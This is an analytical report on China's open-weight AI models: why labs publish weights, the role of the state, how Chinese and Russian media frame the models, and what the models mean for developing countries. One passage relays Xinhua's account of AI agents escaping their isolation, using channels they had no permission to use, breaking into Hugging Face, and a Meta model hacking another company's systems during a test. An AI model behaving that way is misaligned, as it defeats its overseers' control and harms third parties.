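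Kotasthane and colleagues accept that serving users is expensive but deny that this explains why labs release open weights. They argue that Chinese cloud companies have spare capacity. They also point out that Alibaba, which has the most computing power, publishes the most, while startups with few chips often tried to stay closed. The argument about spare capacity is weaker, because idle servers in Guizhou may be the wrong kind or in the wrong place for a lab that is short of chips. They also mention pressure on Chinese cloud companies to raise prices, which would be odd in a market with too much supply.

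The comparison between companies is more persuasive, but it has exceptions. Alibaba sells computing, so it can gain from openness even without a chip shortage, yet it did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max. ByteDance also has large data centres and keeps most of its models closed, which fits the theory that labs open their models because they are short of chips.

Timing is a bigger problem for the theory that a chip shortage pushed the labs to open their models. American chip controls date from October 2022, so Moonshot and Z.ai were already short of chips in 2024, when their best models were closed. The shortage probably meant they gave up less by opening their models than OpenAI would have, but it wasn't why they did it. They changed course after they saw how much attention R1, an open model, got in early 2025.

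### Five explanations from the Takshashila Institution

Kotasthane and colleagues wrote their August 2026 paper for the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. They offer five explanations for China's open models, and argue that all five are at work:

- Chinese models are cheap to train, so a lab gives up less by publishing them.
- Open models bring China prestige and influence.
- Free models make it harder for American labs to charge for theirs.
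- China can absorb the losses, because controls on moving savings abroad leave its state banks with cheap money to lend and invest.
- Free models create demand for things China sells, such as cloud services, hardware and solar panels.

The first explanation relies on DeepSeek's disclosure that R1 cost $294,000 to train, which the paper compares with the hundreds of millions that American labs spend. Many people have misunderstood that figure, which covers only the extra training that turned an existing model, V3, into R1. DeepSeek had already spent about $6 million on V3's main training run, not counting earlier experiments. Elsewhere the paper puts the cost of training a leading open-weight model in 2026 at around $200 million. Lee's estimate that Chinese companies spend less than a tenth of what the top American ones do may well be right, but $200 million is still a lot to spend on a model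 and then give it away.

How much of the saving comes from copying is disputed. American labs and officials accuse Chinese labs of distillation, which here means collecting huge numbers of answers from American models, against their owners' terms, and training on them. OpenAI accused DeepSeek in early 2025, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) lists Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai among the labs that have since faced the same charge. Alleged distillation was also one of the grounds for the House investigation, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to make Kimi K3. Kotasthane and colleagues note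 that Kimi K3 has sometimes called itself Claude, which fits the accusation but could also happen if the model had learned from Claude's answers that other people had posted online. DeepSeek gave a similar explanation for R1, telling reviewers at the journal *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, though its base model had learned from web pages that may have included AI-written text. The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba bought in 2016, dismissed "tired accusations" in an editorial on the charge against Moonshot, *US aims to dominate AI but China’s open-source approach is unstoppable* (2026), but this was not an answer from Moonshot itself. Even if the accusations are all true, they explain how a lab could afford to give its model away, not why it would want to, since lower costs would also let it sell the model at a low price.

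All five explanations fit the fact that Chinese labs publish weights, so that fact is not evidence for one over another. Comparing the predictions on which they differ is more useful.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap training | Labs stop publishing as their models get more expensive | Mixed. Alibaba held back Qwen3-Max, but Moonshot published its flagship, Kimi K3 |
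| Prestige | The state rewards labs for fame abroad, even if they earn little | True of DeepSeek, but only after it was famous |
| Weakening American labs | A Chinese lab that takes the overall lead closes its best model | Untested, since no Chinese lab has taken the lead |
| Cheap capital | The labs with the most state money are the most open | Mostly false. DeepSeek published its flagships before Z.ai did |
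| Infrastructure | Companies that sell cloud services are the most open | Mixed. Alibaba fits, ByteDance doesn't, and DeepSeek has no cloud to sell |

There are too few labs for any of these tests to be decisive. The prediction about a leading lab is the most worth watching, because it follows directly from what Yang said in 2024 and because, if it came true, it would mean a reversal of the behaviour that the other explanations are meant to explain.

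Kotasthane and colleagues argue that a strategy with five separate reasons behind it should last even if one of them fails. That would follow if all five were known to matter, but the evidence for some is thin, and they acknowledge that two start from opposite assumptions. If training is cheap, labs have little need for subsidised capital to cover their losses. They answer that costs have fallen but remain high enough for cheap capital to matter, which is plausible but makes both explanations harder to refute.

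### Did the state lead or follow?

DeepSeek published V2 in May 2024 and V3 that December. Meinhardt and colleagues write that Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a high-level symposium only after V3 had attracted attention. R1 followed in January 2025, and Baidu, Moonshot and Z.ai published flagship weights that June and July. The State Council issued its AI+ plan in late August, after all four companies had chosen openness. By March 2026 the industry minister, Li Lecheng, was boasting that Chinese open models ranked first in global downloads (Xinhua, *China's AI ecosystem leads global adoption, powers innovation drive*, 2026). In July Xi himself called for openness.

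This record suggests that the labs chose openness and the state followed. The strongest evidence that the state led is that officials had praised open source since 2017 and had endorsed open-source AI abroad in 2023, before most foreigners had heard of DeepSeek. The labs probably inferred from this that publishing weights would not get them into trouble. But official support did not persuade Z.ai, Moonshot or Baidu to publish their flagship models, which they apparently did in response to DeepSeek's R1.

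Several American accounts describe more of a plan. Cheung and Wang call Beijing's support for open weights "a calculated strategy", and the House committees call open-weight distribution a deliberate strategy. Luong's *Two Loops* is less consistent. Its introduction leaves open whether China prefers openness or has adapted to necessity, while its conclusion, as Kotasthane and colleagues quote it, calls the approach "a coherent doctrine". Most of the evidence these accounts give of official support for open models in particular dates from 2025 or later, so it can show that Beijing has a strategy now but not that it had one before the labs chose openness.

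Cheung and Wang identify a domestic reason for the state to like open weights. Ministries, banks and the army can run an open model offline, on secret data, without relying on a company that might cut them off. At least 72 local government agencies had adopted versions of DeepSeek's models by March 2025, according to a report that Meinhardt and colleagues cite. But a ministry could get the same security from a private copy of the weights, so the state's own needs don't explain why DeepSeek would publish them to the whole world.

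The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission writes that China's leaders have pressed labs to use Chinese hardware. Neither Cheung and Wang nor Kotasthane and colleagues describe any comparable pressure to publish weights. The Takshashila paper suggests that Beijing saw the value of a trend toward open weights that it had not started, and then encouraged it. That explanation fits this record better than a plan from the top.

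Beijing's own decision was to let the labs keep publishing their models' weights. By early 2026 its internet regulator had registered 820 language models, so officials knew who was making them and could have told the labs to stop. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that regulators were consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about whether foreigners should keep free access to the weights.

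## How do Chinese and Russian-language media present the models?

Chinese state media presented foreigners' free access to Chinese models as a lasting national commitment while regulators were asking the labs whether that access should continue. From July to November 2026, state media described open models as China's way of closing an "intelligence gap" between rich and poor countries and freeing developers from expensive American services. Their best evidence comes from programmers in Kenya who use the models. Much of the rest consists of Xi Jinping's speeches, download totals, and praise from foreigners that one Chinese outlet after another repeats. Some of the scholars they interview doubt that free models can achieve all this. Russia's state news agency and a Moscow postgraduate's journal article treat Chinese AI mainly as a matter of diplomacy among developing countries.

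### The phrase "intelligence gap"

"Intelligence gap" (智能鸿沟) adapts the older phrase "digital divide" (数字鸿沟), which refers to unequal access to the internet and to devices. It keeps the Chinese word for "chasm" (鸿沟) and replaces "digital" with the "intelligence" of "artificial intelligence". Xiao Qian, a deputy head of Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance, compared the two in *当鸿沟不断拉大，普惠如何实现？* (2026), a group interview in the overseas edition of People's Daily. Xiao said that closing the digital divide mostly meant getting people connected, while closing the intelligence gap also means enabling them to create something of value with the technology, which takes computing power, data, energy and skilled people.

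The phrase "intelligence gap" was part of Chinese diplomacy by October 2023, when Beijing issued the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). The Initiative calls for cooperation with and aid to developing countries to close the intelligence gap and the gap in their capacity to govern AI. The official English version drops the slogan and refers only to "the gap in AI". The Initiative endorses open-source AI in a separate clause.

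In another, less often quoted clause of the Chinese text, Beijing asks anyone who supplies AI to other countries to respect their sovereignty and obey their laws, and opposes using a lead in AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs. It probably had American companies in mind. China had no dominant models abroad in 2023, but now that it does, the clause is a reasonable standard for judging them.

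In November 2024 Xi told the G20 summit in Rio de Janeiro that AI should not be a game of rich countries and the wealthy, a line that China Daily repeated in a March 2025 opinion piece about Africa. The State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025, released seven months after DeepSeek's R1, mentioned open source and the global intelligence gap in the same sentence. Officials therefore worried about a gap before Chinese open models succeeded, and gave those models prominence as a remedy only afterward, which fits the record of the government following its labs' lead.

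### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

Most of the later coverage refers to Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The official bilingual text has four main points.

- **Openness.** Countries should encourage open source and sharing, and use AI to upgrade old industries and build new ones.
- **Security and control.** Governments should take AI's risks seriously and set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI is "always under human control". They should also oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others.
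- **Culture.** AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations, and humanity's common values should shape the values of AI.
- **Global governance.** The United Nations should have an important role, and countries should align their AI strategies, rules and technical standards. They should help the Global South build its capacity, to bridge "the AI and digital divides" and avoid a new historical injustice.

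In Xinhua's Chinese text of the speech, Xi used the term 数智鸿沟, roughly "digital and intelligence gap", rather than 智能鸿沟. His term merges the old phrase with the new one. The difference is small, and journalists kept using the older term. More importantly, Xi mentioned open source in his first point, about economic growth, and the gap in his fourth, about governance and aid, and he never claimed that open models would close the gap. He named no lab or model, and his specific promises to developing countries were training places, cooperation centres and a weather-warning system.

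Xi's point about security is in tension with his point about openness. His complaint about "overstretching" national security is probably aimed at American chip controls, although he named no country. But his demand for human control also applies to Chinese labs. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so a government that takes this demand seriously has a reason to hesitate before allowing the release of the strongest models. Xi did not discuss this problem and said only that oversight must be precise and that measures against loss of control must keep improving.

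Foreign and Chinese readers also got slightly different versions of Xi's speech. In Chinese, Xi says that China gives equal weight to development and security, the standard official pairing. In the official English, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which sounds more cautious.

Journalists took up a different passage, in which Xi asked a series of questions about AI. People's Daily used one of them, how AI can benefit everyone when the divide keeps widening, as the headline of its 29 July interview. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), from the Communist Party tabloid Global Times, opens with the same questions. The tabloid sent it abroad on 14 August through PR Newswire, a paid press release service, and the Australian news agency AAP carried it on its website.

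### The case for open source in August

The fullest argument that open models close the gap is *以开源消弭鸿沟，中国AI的“迭代逻辑”* ("Closing the gap with open source: the 'iterative logic' of Chinese AI"), which *Global Times* published on 5 August 2026. Its author directs research on the BRICS group of emerging economies and the G20 at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank.

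The essay starts with figures attributed to the International Monetary Fund. About 94% of people in high-income countries use the internet and two thirds have basic digital skills, compared with 23% and under 5% in low-income countries. High-income countries have about 77% of the world's data-centre capacity, and low-income countries have less than 0.1%. The author warns that a poor country that builds its economy on foreign AI will lose part of its output to rich countries and big companies through cloud bills, model fees, licences, imported equipment and the extraction of data.

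China is supposed to break this pattern because its leading models cost about a quarter as much per token as American ones, its AI suits the industries that developing countries already have, and open source lets those countries build on its models themselves.

The warning about lost income is a good one, but the author applies it only to the West. A company in Lagos that downloads Qwen pays no model or licence fee, and it keeps its data if it runs the model on its own machines. But it still needs a server or a cloud account, and Chinese firms sell both. The essay opens by celebrating more than $480 billion of Chinese AI-related exports in the first half of 2026, a total that depends heavily on hardware such as chips, sensors and optical equipment. It describes this trade as the export of a whole system, including computing, algorithms, standards and solutions, which is close to how an American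 analyst who suspects a plan to build dependence would describe it.

The essay is also candid about what China gets from foreign developers. Open source, according to the essay, draws on ingenuity from around the world and lets China make up for weak hardware with better algorithms and a bigger ecosystem. On this account, independent developers abroad contribute as well as benefit. The essay also concedes that the United States is ahead in original research, top models and computing power.

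Its evidence of Chinese success is weaker. It gives Chinese models two thirds of the "global" market in the third week of July, but this is again only their share of OpenRouter. It says Chinese companies provide model services in more than 140 countries and regions, without saying how many people use them or whether the models are open. Its examples are a port's loading software in Peru and online shopping in Russia, and neither obviously involves downloaded weights.

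On 20 August, People's Daily set out the doctrine on its theory page in *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods* (Xue and Chen, 2026), by scholars from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The title presents public goods as a way for China to lead. The party's own newspaper evidently treats generosity and influence as compatible, so evidence that China gains influence from its models would not by itself show that the official account is insincere.

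### Kenyan developers and American accidents

The coverage became more specific in September. On the 1st, Xinhua's *Chinese AI gaining popularity in Kenya for affordability, performance, customization* (2026) quoted named people in Nairobi who do much the same work as the imaginary developer who adapts Qwen for farmers. Michael Michie runs EverseTech, a startup that works on local AI hardware and business applications. "Most of my clients choose the Chinese one," Michie said, because of cost and because Kenya has few of the graphics chips that AI needs. Mbugua Njihia, a Kenyan technology expert, said that developers could download a model and retrain it on a fairly small dataset for a local language or industry. Sentai Simons and Daniele Pisani built JibuDocs, which searches and summarises large collections of documents, on a Chinese model. Simons's team uses both DeepSeek and Qwen and values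 being able to train them further on a company's own data.

This is the most useful reporting in the Chinese coverage because it shows how people use the weights. None of these uses is possible with DeepSeek's free app alone. Still, Xinhua chose satisfied users, and Michie's company benefits when customers want to run AI on local machines. The article doesn't give prices or the number of clients, and its only usage figures are for OpenRouter and Hugging Face, not Kenya. Michie's claim that Chinese models now handle the same complex tasks as frontier models may well be true for summarising documents, but the best closed models remain clearly ahead on harder work.

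Two days later Xinhua's Korean service published a very different argument. *AI '통제 이탈' 논란 속...中 오픈웨이트 모델 존재감 부상* (2026) begins with accidents at American labs. On 6 August Meta confirmed that one of its models had got out of control during a test of its hacking skills and broken into another company's systems, after similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In the OpenAI case, according to reports by two American research organisations that Xinhua cites, about 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and documents through channels they had no permission to use. Around 700 then broke into Hugging Face.

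Xinhua then argues that these incidents, together with high prices, have made users nervous about closed models. It says open-weight models are cheaper and reduce the risk of leaked data because customers can run them on their own machines. The article adds that OpenAI used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and concludes that such models can be irreplaceable at a critical moment. It does not name the model or explain why another would not have worked.

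Running a model locally protects a customer's data from the model's maker, but it does nothing to prevent what happened in the American incidents, where models acted against their makers' wishes. A Chinese model with the same hacking skills could misbehave on anyone's server, and Moonshot or Alibaba could not stop it. Xinhua reports no comparable test of a Chinese model, so the article gives no reason to think Chinese models are better behaved. Xinhua's argument is also hard to reconcile with Xi's demand, seven weeks earlier, that AI stay under human control.

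This Xinhua article uses American businesses as its examples, such as the legal technology company Harvey, which built its Tenet model on Kimi K3. It does not mention developing countries. On 25 August open-weight models processed 54% of the tokens that passed through a service run by Vercel, an American company that hosts developers' applications, down from a record 62% three days earlier. Xinhua attributes this share mainly to Chinese models but gives no figure for them. It also reports that in August Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first open-weight model in Qwen's top "Max" tier. Alibaba had withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max.

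Both September articles present openness as a solution, but to different problems. One is about Kenyan companies that lack money and chips, while the Korean article is for readers who could afford American AI but might distrust it.

### The BRICS summit

Xinhua reported that Xi proposed an initiative for open-source AI that benefits everyone (人工智能开源普惠倡议) at the BRICS summit in New Delhi on 13 September, as the first of five proposals in his speech. China would build an open-source AI zone for BRICS members, support joint work on large language models and hold training courses. In its report, Xinhua does not explain what the zone would contain that Hugging Face and Alibaba's ModelScope do not already offer.

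A few days later, *学习进行时丨让新兴技术照亮共同繁荣之路* (2026), a Xinhua commentary that China Youth Net also carried, interpreted the speech for readers. It said that China does not seek digital hegemony or impose technological blockades, and wants to turn advanced technology into public goods. Its evidence was a series of Xi's own remarks, the earliest from 2022. It named no developer or company and gave no user figures for any BRICS country.

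Neither this commentary nor the August essay in *Global Times* mentions the regulators' consultations about foreign access to the weights. This is a serious omission, because a reader in Brazil or South Africa deciding whether to build on Qwen would want to know that the supply of future versions is under discussion.

### A Kenyan commentary comes back to China

On 10 October Haiwainet, the website of People's Daily's overseas edition, published *中国人工智能为全球南方注入技术发展动力* (2026) in a series called "Foreign media say". The article summarised a commentary from Kenya's state broadcaster, the Kenya Broadcasting Corporation. According to the summary, Chinese open models had passed 10 billion downloads and let engineers in Nairobi, Lagos and Cairo adapt AI to local languages and conditions. It also said that China was helping countries build their own capacity and that the world needed an open ecosystem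 rather than walled gardens. Haiwainet did not give the commentary's author or title, so a reader could take one writer's opinion for the broadcaster's.

Two weeks later the news portal China.com.cn carried *赋能发展中国家 世界人工智能合作组织推动弥合全球智能鸿沟* (2026), which China Daily's website had published the day before. This article does name the writer of a Kenya Broadcasting Corporation commentary, the international relations scholar Cavince Adhere, and gives the commentary's title, in Chinese, as "Why the rise of Chinese AI can benefit the Global South". It gives the same figure of 10 billion downloads and lists the same three cities in the same order. It adds that Chinese models account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, that engineers can adapt them without paying Silicon Valley's giants, and that openness is an excellent antidote to "digital colonialism".

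The two Chinese articles very probably draw on the same commentary, because they share the broadcaster, the argument, the main figure and the cities. The sentences they quote differ, but each article could have chosen different ones from the same text. The match is not certain, because Haiwainet named no author and Adhere could have written twice for the same website.

The 10 billion downloads almost certainly come from the industry ministry's July announcement.

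| Date in 2026 | Publisher | What became of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | China's industry ministry | Announces 10 billion downloads |
| By 10 October | Kenya Broadcasting Corporation | Publishes it in a commentary |
| 10 October | Haiwainet | Reports it as what foreign media say |
| 23 October | China Daily | Repeats it and names Adhere |
| 24 October | China.com.cn and Sina | Republish China Daily's article |
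| 21 November | People's Daily | Repeats it and credits the ministry |

All these articles rest on one announcement with no published method, but a Chinese reader could see the number four or five times that autumn and suppose that Kenyans had confirmed it. Sina's copy came through yet another outlet, Qianlong. The other two foreign voices in China Daily's article also came from Chinese media. Pakistan's representative to the UN in Geneva, speaking to Xinhua, expected WAICO, the Shanghai-based AI body, to bring developing countries real benefits. A Laotian minister, writing for China Daily itself, praised China's leadership in AI governance.

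This does not mean that Adhere's opinion is insincere or that Chinese media invented it. In June, Adhere had argued in the Kenyan newspaper *The Star* that Africa could learn from China and become a "co-creator of solutions" instead of a passive consumer (*Africa needs strong AI governance framework to harness technology*, 2026). Kenyan media have also carried related views from others. In an opinion piece for Nairobi's Capital FM, republished by allAfrica, Elijah Mwangi asked whether AI could be a field for cooperation rather than "strategic containment" (*Kenya: AI Governance Must Rise Above Cold War Thinking*, 2026). Njaaga reports in *The Standard* that Kenyan researchers want African governments to build home-grown systems on Chinese open models rather than simply import technology (*Kenya researchers push African ownership of Chinese AI models*).

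That last demand is close to what Haiwainet praises, but the Kenyan researchers aim for African ownership and treat Chinese models as something to build on, while the Chinese retelling is mainly about China and presents the models as a gift.

### Chinese AI in Russian publications

Chinese readers also see foreign praise for Chinese AI in Russian state media. The day after Xi's BRICS speech, the news agency Sputnik published *俄专家：金砖国家应倾听并认真研究中国人工智能倡议* (2026) on its Chinese-language site. The article relayed Chinese state television's account of the speech and quoted a Russian expert who thought that BRICS countries should study Xi's AI proposals carefully, and that China was the member able to lead the group in AI. Sputnik wrote it for people who read Chinese, so it is evidence of Russian diplomacy towards China more than of what Russians read about DeepSeek.

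In June, an academic journal published *Participation of the Global South in International Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Zhang, 2026), a Russian-language article by a postgraduate at Moscow State University. The article contrasts two views of AI. In the first, which Zhang considers dominant in the West, governments mainly try to prevent risks, even if this slows development and limits cooperation. In the second, poor countries' main problem is their lack of data, computing power and skilled people, and international rules should help them catch up. Zhang places Chinese scholars close to the second view and concludes that China is helping to narrow the gap and give developing countries more say.

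Zhang calls the gap цифровой разрыв, the ordinary Russian term for the digital divide. In the summary of the findings, Zhang credits China with spreading AI technology but does not single out open weights. Zhang is concerned with who writes the rules, whereas Xinhua celebrates a product that developers can download. The article lists "external geotechnological pressure" among the obstacles that developing countries face, a phrase broad enough to cover sanctions and export controls. This complaint is similar to Xi's about national security and would be familiar in Moscow.

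Zhang's argument is also less independent of China's own than its place of publication suggests. Several of the scholars Zhang relies on are Chinese, including Jiang Tianjiao, who appears to be the Fudan University researcher China Daily interviewed in July.

Chinese AI probably appeals to ordinary Russian users more for practical reasons than for ideas about global governance. Someone who cannot open an OpenAI account may try DeepSeek because it is available. A journal article and a Sputnik report do not show how Russian newspapers, or programmers on sites such as Habr, weigh sanctions and access against the models' quality. Russians can also read the Chinese case directly in the Russian edition of People's Daily Online.

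### Doubts in the Chinese coverage

Chinese state media do print doubts about what open models can achieve, and some of the best are in the People's Daily interview of 29 July. Asked how far open source could close the gaps in computing power and talent, Xiao answered that it makes AI easier to use and build on, but cannot remove differences in computing power, money and top specialists. Xiao added that a country with an open model will still find it hard to keep innovating if it lacks data centres, data and trained people. Xiao considered open source an important tool but insufficient on its own, and thought that the gap was still widening for many low-income countries.

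In the same interview, Cui Shoujun, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, argued that a country that has never had its own team train a large model cannot judge how a proposed technical standard would affect it, and so has to accept other people's definitions. Downloading Qwen would not give a government that experience. The August essay in *Global Times* boasted that China had led or taken part in writing more than a quarter of international AI standards. By Cui's reasoning, a country without training experience would have to accept the definitions that China and others wrote into those standards.

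Other warnings concern dependence. In *Experts praise Beijing's role in bridging global AI divide*, a China Daily article from July, Yang (2026) interviewed Jiang, who said that developing countries have valuable local data but often send it abroad for processing because they lack computers. The profits from the South's data then stay in the North. At a forum in Cairo on 30 September, the former Egyptian prime minister Essam Sharaf said that AI could deepen the Global South's dependence on outside software, algorithms, data and computing power. Xinhua reported the remark in *China provides practical pathway for Global South countries to seize opportunities* (2026), which *Global Times* carried.

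These warnings would apply just as well to an Egyptian hospital that sends its records to a server in Hangzhou. The coverage avoids this conclusion by counting China as part of the Global South and warning only of dependence on the North. Cai Fang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the Cairo forum that "China and other Global South countries" face similar tasks in AI, according to Xinhua's paraphrase. In computing power, though, China is far closer to America than to Kenya.

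The doubts that appear in print also tend to support more Chinese involvement. If free weights are not enough, poor countries need training and infrastructure, and in the same interview Xiao praised China's offers of courses and cooperation centres. But Xiao also warned about dependence, without saying on whose technology, and that warning could apply to Chinese models. Asked whether the spread of AI would make cultures more alike, Xiao replied that the real threat to diversity was unequal ability, because countries that cannot develop AI themselves have to depend on the same technology, platform and ecosystem.

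## Do the models narrow the gap for developing countries and independent developers?

Chinese open-weight models narrow the gap for developers who have a decent computer, the skill to adapt a model and enough text in their own language. They do much less for countries that are short of electricity, data centres and engineers. Beijing has promised help with training and cooperation, but in November 2026 its officials were still talking about future results. The clearest examples of local models come from Singapore, which is rich, and Malaysia, which is fairly well off. In Indonesia, a much larger and poorer country, most technology companies don't use AI, by one local estimate.

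### What China offers besides the weights

On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO is not part of the United Nations, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

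*China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), a commentary from the London think tank Chatham House, describes all 29 WAICO founders as countries of the Global South. That description fits Indonesia, Brazil and Senegal better than Russia and Belarus, which are also founders. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Togo, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, Chinese officials counted 38 founding members.

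*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from the RCC, a telecoms body of former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as aligning technical standards, making different countries' systems work together and supporting open-source AI. *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, an explainer that the magazine India's World prepared with AI assistance, adds training and coordination with the UN to the list.

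Each member apparently has a vote on WAICO's council, which will try to reach consensus and otherwise decide by a two-thirds majority. Anna Sytnik (2026), in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, an article for the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*, asks whether this will turn the Global South's numerical majority into a technological one or just widen China's influence. Members can settle a technical standard by majority vote, but they can't get data centres that way, and a few countries still control most of the computing power and the best models.

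Xi's most specific pledge was 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). China plans to provide them through cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union, BRICS and ASEAN.

This comes to 1,000 places a year. If WAICO's 38 members shared them equally, each would get about 26, or fewer if some places went to developing countries outside WAICO. Twenty-six good engineers a year would make a difference in Laos, but hardly in Indonesia, which has more than 280 million people. The pledge's value also depends on what counts as a place, which could be anything from a week of seminars to a university degree.

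At the same conference, Beijing released an action plan on AI cooperation and development, another on ethics and governance, and an initiative to make AI agents from different developers work together. It also promised more support for the use of Chinese AI applications abroad. That support would help Chinese companies find customers whether or not their models were open.

By early November Beijing had recruited members and ratified the WAICO agreement, but had achieved little else. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said that China would promote open-source AI and encourage countries to build systems suited to their own cultures. Wang promised down-to-earth results "as soon as possible" but named none in the remarks published in ITHome's *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程，已有 38 国作为创始成员国加入* (2026). The Standing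 Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the agreement on 6 November. Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first member to ratify it and would keep working to get the organisation running, Xinhua reported.

The provincial government of Guangxi, which borders Vietnam, has moved faster. In 2025 it put 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) into a China-Malaysia centre for AI applications near Kuala Lumpur, according to The Wire China. Its partner is Zetrix, a Malaysian blockchain company, and the centre's showroom displays the work of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei. Under Guangxi's slogan for such projects, research happens in China's big cities, integration in Guangxi and "application" in Southeast Asia. Malaysians may get useful products as customers in this arrangement, but the ability to make such products stays in China.

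### The comparison with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

China has founded a successful international organisation before. It opened the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in 2016. Many people in the West expected the bank to be a tool of Chinese policy. Srinivas and Bedford (2025), in *China-Based Multilateral Development Banks and Their Role in Global Development Finance*, examined its accounts and governance and found a credible multilateral lender. The development news site Devex, in *AIIB turns 10*, credits it with 326 projects and more than $60 billion in approved spending. The bank's membership grew from 57 in 2016 to 110 in 2025.

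The AIIB's record is a good reason not to dismiss WAICO just because China founded it. But the two organisations differ in ways that make the bank an unreliable guide to what WAICO will do for poor countries.

The AIIB has about $100 billion to lend. A government can apply for a loan to build a power station, and outsiders can later check whether it was built. Neither RCC nor India's World lists lending among WAICO's functions. In AI, poor countries most lack expensive equipment and the electricity to run it, and WAICO has announced no money for either. Even if WAICO does its work well, it will probably look more like a standards body with a training department than like the AIIB.

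The bank also had members who could resist Beijing. The United States and Japan declined to join, but Britain, Germany, France and India were founders. The AIIB shares half of its financing with other multilateral institutions, such as the World Bank, which helped it win borrowers' trust, according to an opinion article in the Oman Observer. WAICO has no Western members, and India is the only founding member of BRICS that has not joined.

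China may have less formal power in WAICO than in the bank. It holds 26.6% of the bank's shares, and Srinivas and Bedford write that this gives it no unilateral veto. That is true of ordinary loans, but the bank's most important decisions, such as changing its capital, need three quarters of the votes, and China has just enough to block them. If WAICO's members do have equal votes, China has no such veto there. It may not need one, because WAICO has no capital of its own and will depend on whoever pays for its staff and courses, and so far only China has offered.

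Comparing WAICO's first months with the AIIB's first decade would be unfair. The AIIB's founders signed their agreement in June 2015 and the bank opened the following January, so five months after the signing it hadn't financed anything either. A published budget, a list of projects or a joint programme with the World Bank would be early signs that WAICO was developing as the AIIB did.

### What it takes to run a model

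Free weights are only useful to someone with a computer that can hold them. Labs usually store each parameter in 16 bits, but users can round the numbers off to 4 bits, which makes the model four times smaller and slightly worse. The memory it then needs is easy to work out:

memory in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 7 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each needs 3.5 gigabytes of memory (7 × 4 ÷ 8), and an ordinary laptop can run it. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs 1,400 gigabytes at the same precision.

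A common type of AI chip in data centres has 80 gigabytes of memory, and a server usually contains eight of them, or 640 gigabytes. Kimi K3 does not fit in the 1,280 gigabytes of two servers, so it needs at least three, with 24 chips. Three servers leave 520 gigabytes for the model's working memory, which grows with the number and length of the conversations it handles at once. Newer chips have more memory, so the model would need fewer of them, but each costs more.

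Suppose the developer in Nairobi can rent these chips for $2 an hour each. Running 24 of them all month would cost her about $35,000, however many questions farmers asked. If each of her 20,000 farmers asked one question a day, the cost would be about 6 cents a question. If she had only 200 farmers, it would be nearly $6.

A small business wouldn't pay that, so it would rent access from a company that spreads the cost of the chips over thousands of customers.

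A laptop running the small model can answer only one farmer at a time, so the developer would want a desktop computer with a good graphics card to serve all 20,000. She can probably afford one. But a model with 7 billion parameters stores less information and makes more mistakes than Kimi K3, particularly on subjects its training data barely covered, which may include maize diseases in western Kenya.

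The size of some Chinese models, a popular argument for them in Southeast Asia, also makes them harder to run. DeepSeek V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters and Google's open Gemma 4 has 31 billion, so Indonesian developers can do more complex tasks with the Chinese model at little cost, according to The Wire China. "We want the biggest model," said Tze Jin Shee of Entermind AI, a Malaysian consultancy that advises companies on AI. But the number of parameters is only a rough guide to quality. At 4 bits, DeepSeek V4 takes up 800 gigabytes and needs two servers, while Gemma 4 takes up 15.5 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. A consultancy with corporate clients can pay to use the larger model, but a student in Jakarta who wants to run a model at home may be better off with Google's.

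### How much computing poor countries have

Low-income countries, where the gap is widest, have almost none of the world's data-centre capacity. A hospital there that wants to run a large model will very likely have to rent computing power abroad, whoever made the model.

Many of these countries don't have the electricity to run data centres at home. *An Open Door*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, cites an estimate that the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024. All households in sub-Saharan Africa together will use only slightly more by 2030, between 430 and 500 terawatt-hours.

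The difference in investment is just as large. American private investment in AI reached $109.1 billion in 2024. The proposed Africa AI Fund would invest $60 billion across the continent over several years, and its backers have yet to raise the money. CSIS notes that when poor governments spend money on AI, they have less for schools and debt. It cites Argentina, whose president wants the country to lead the region in AI while his government cuts funding for education and science.

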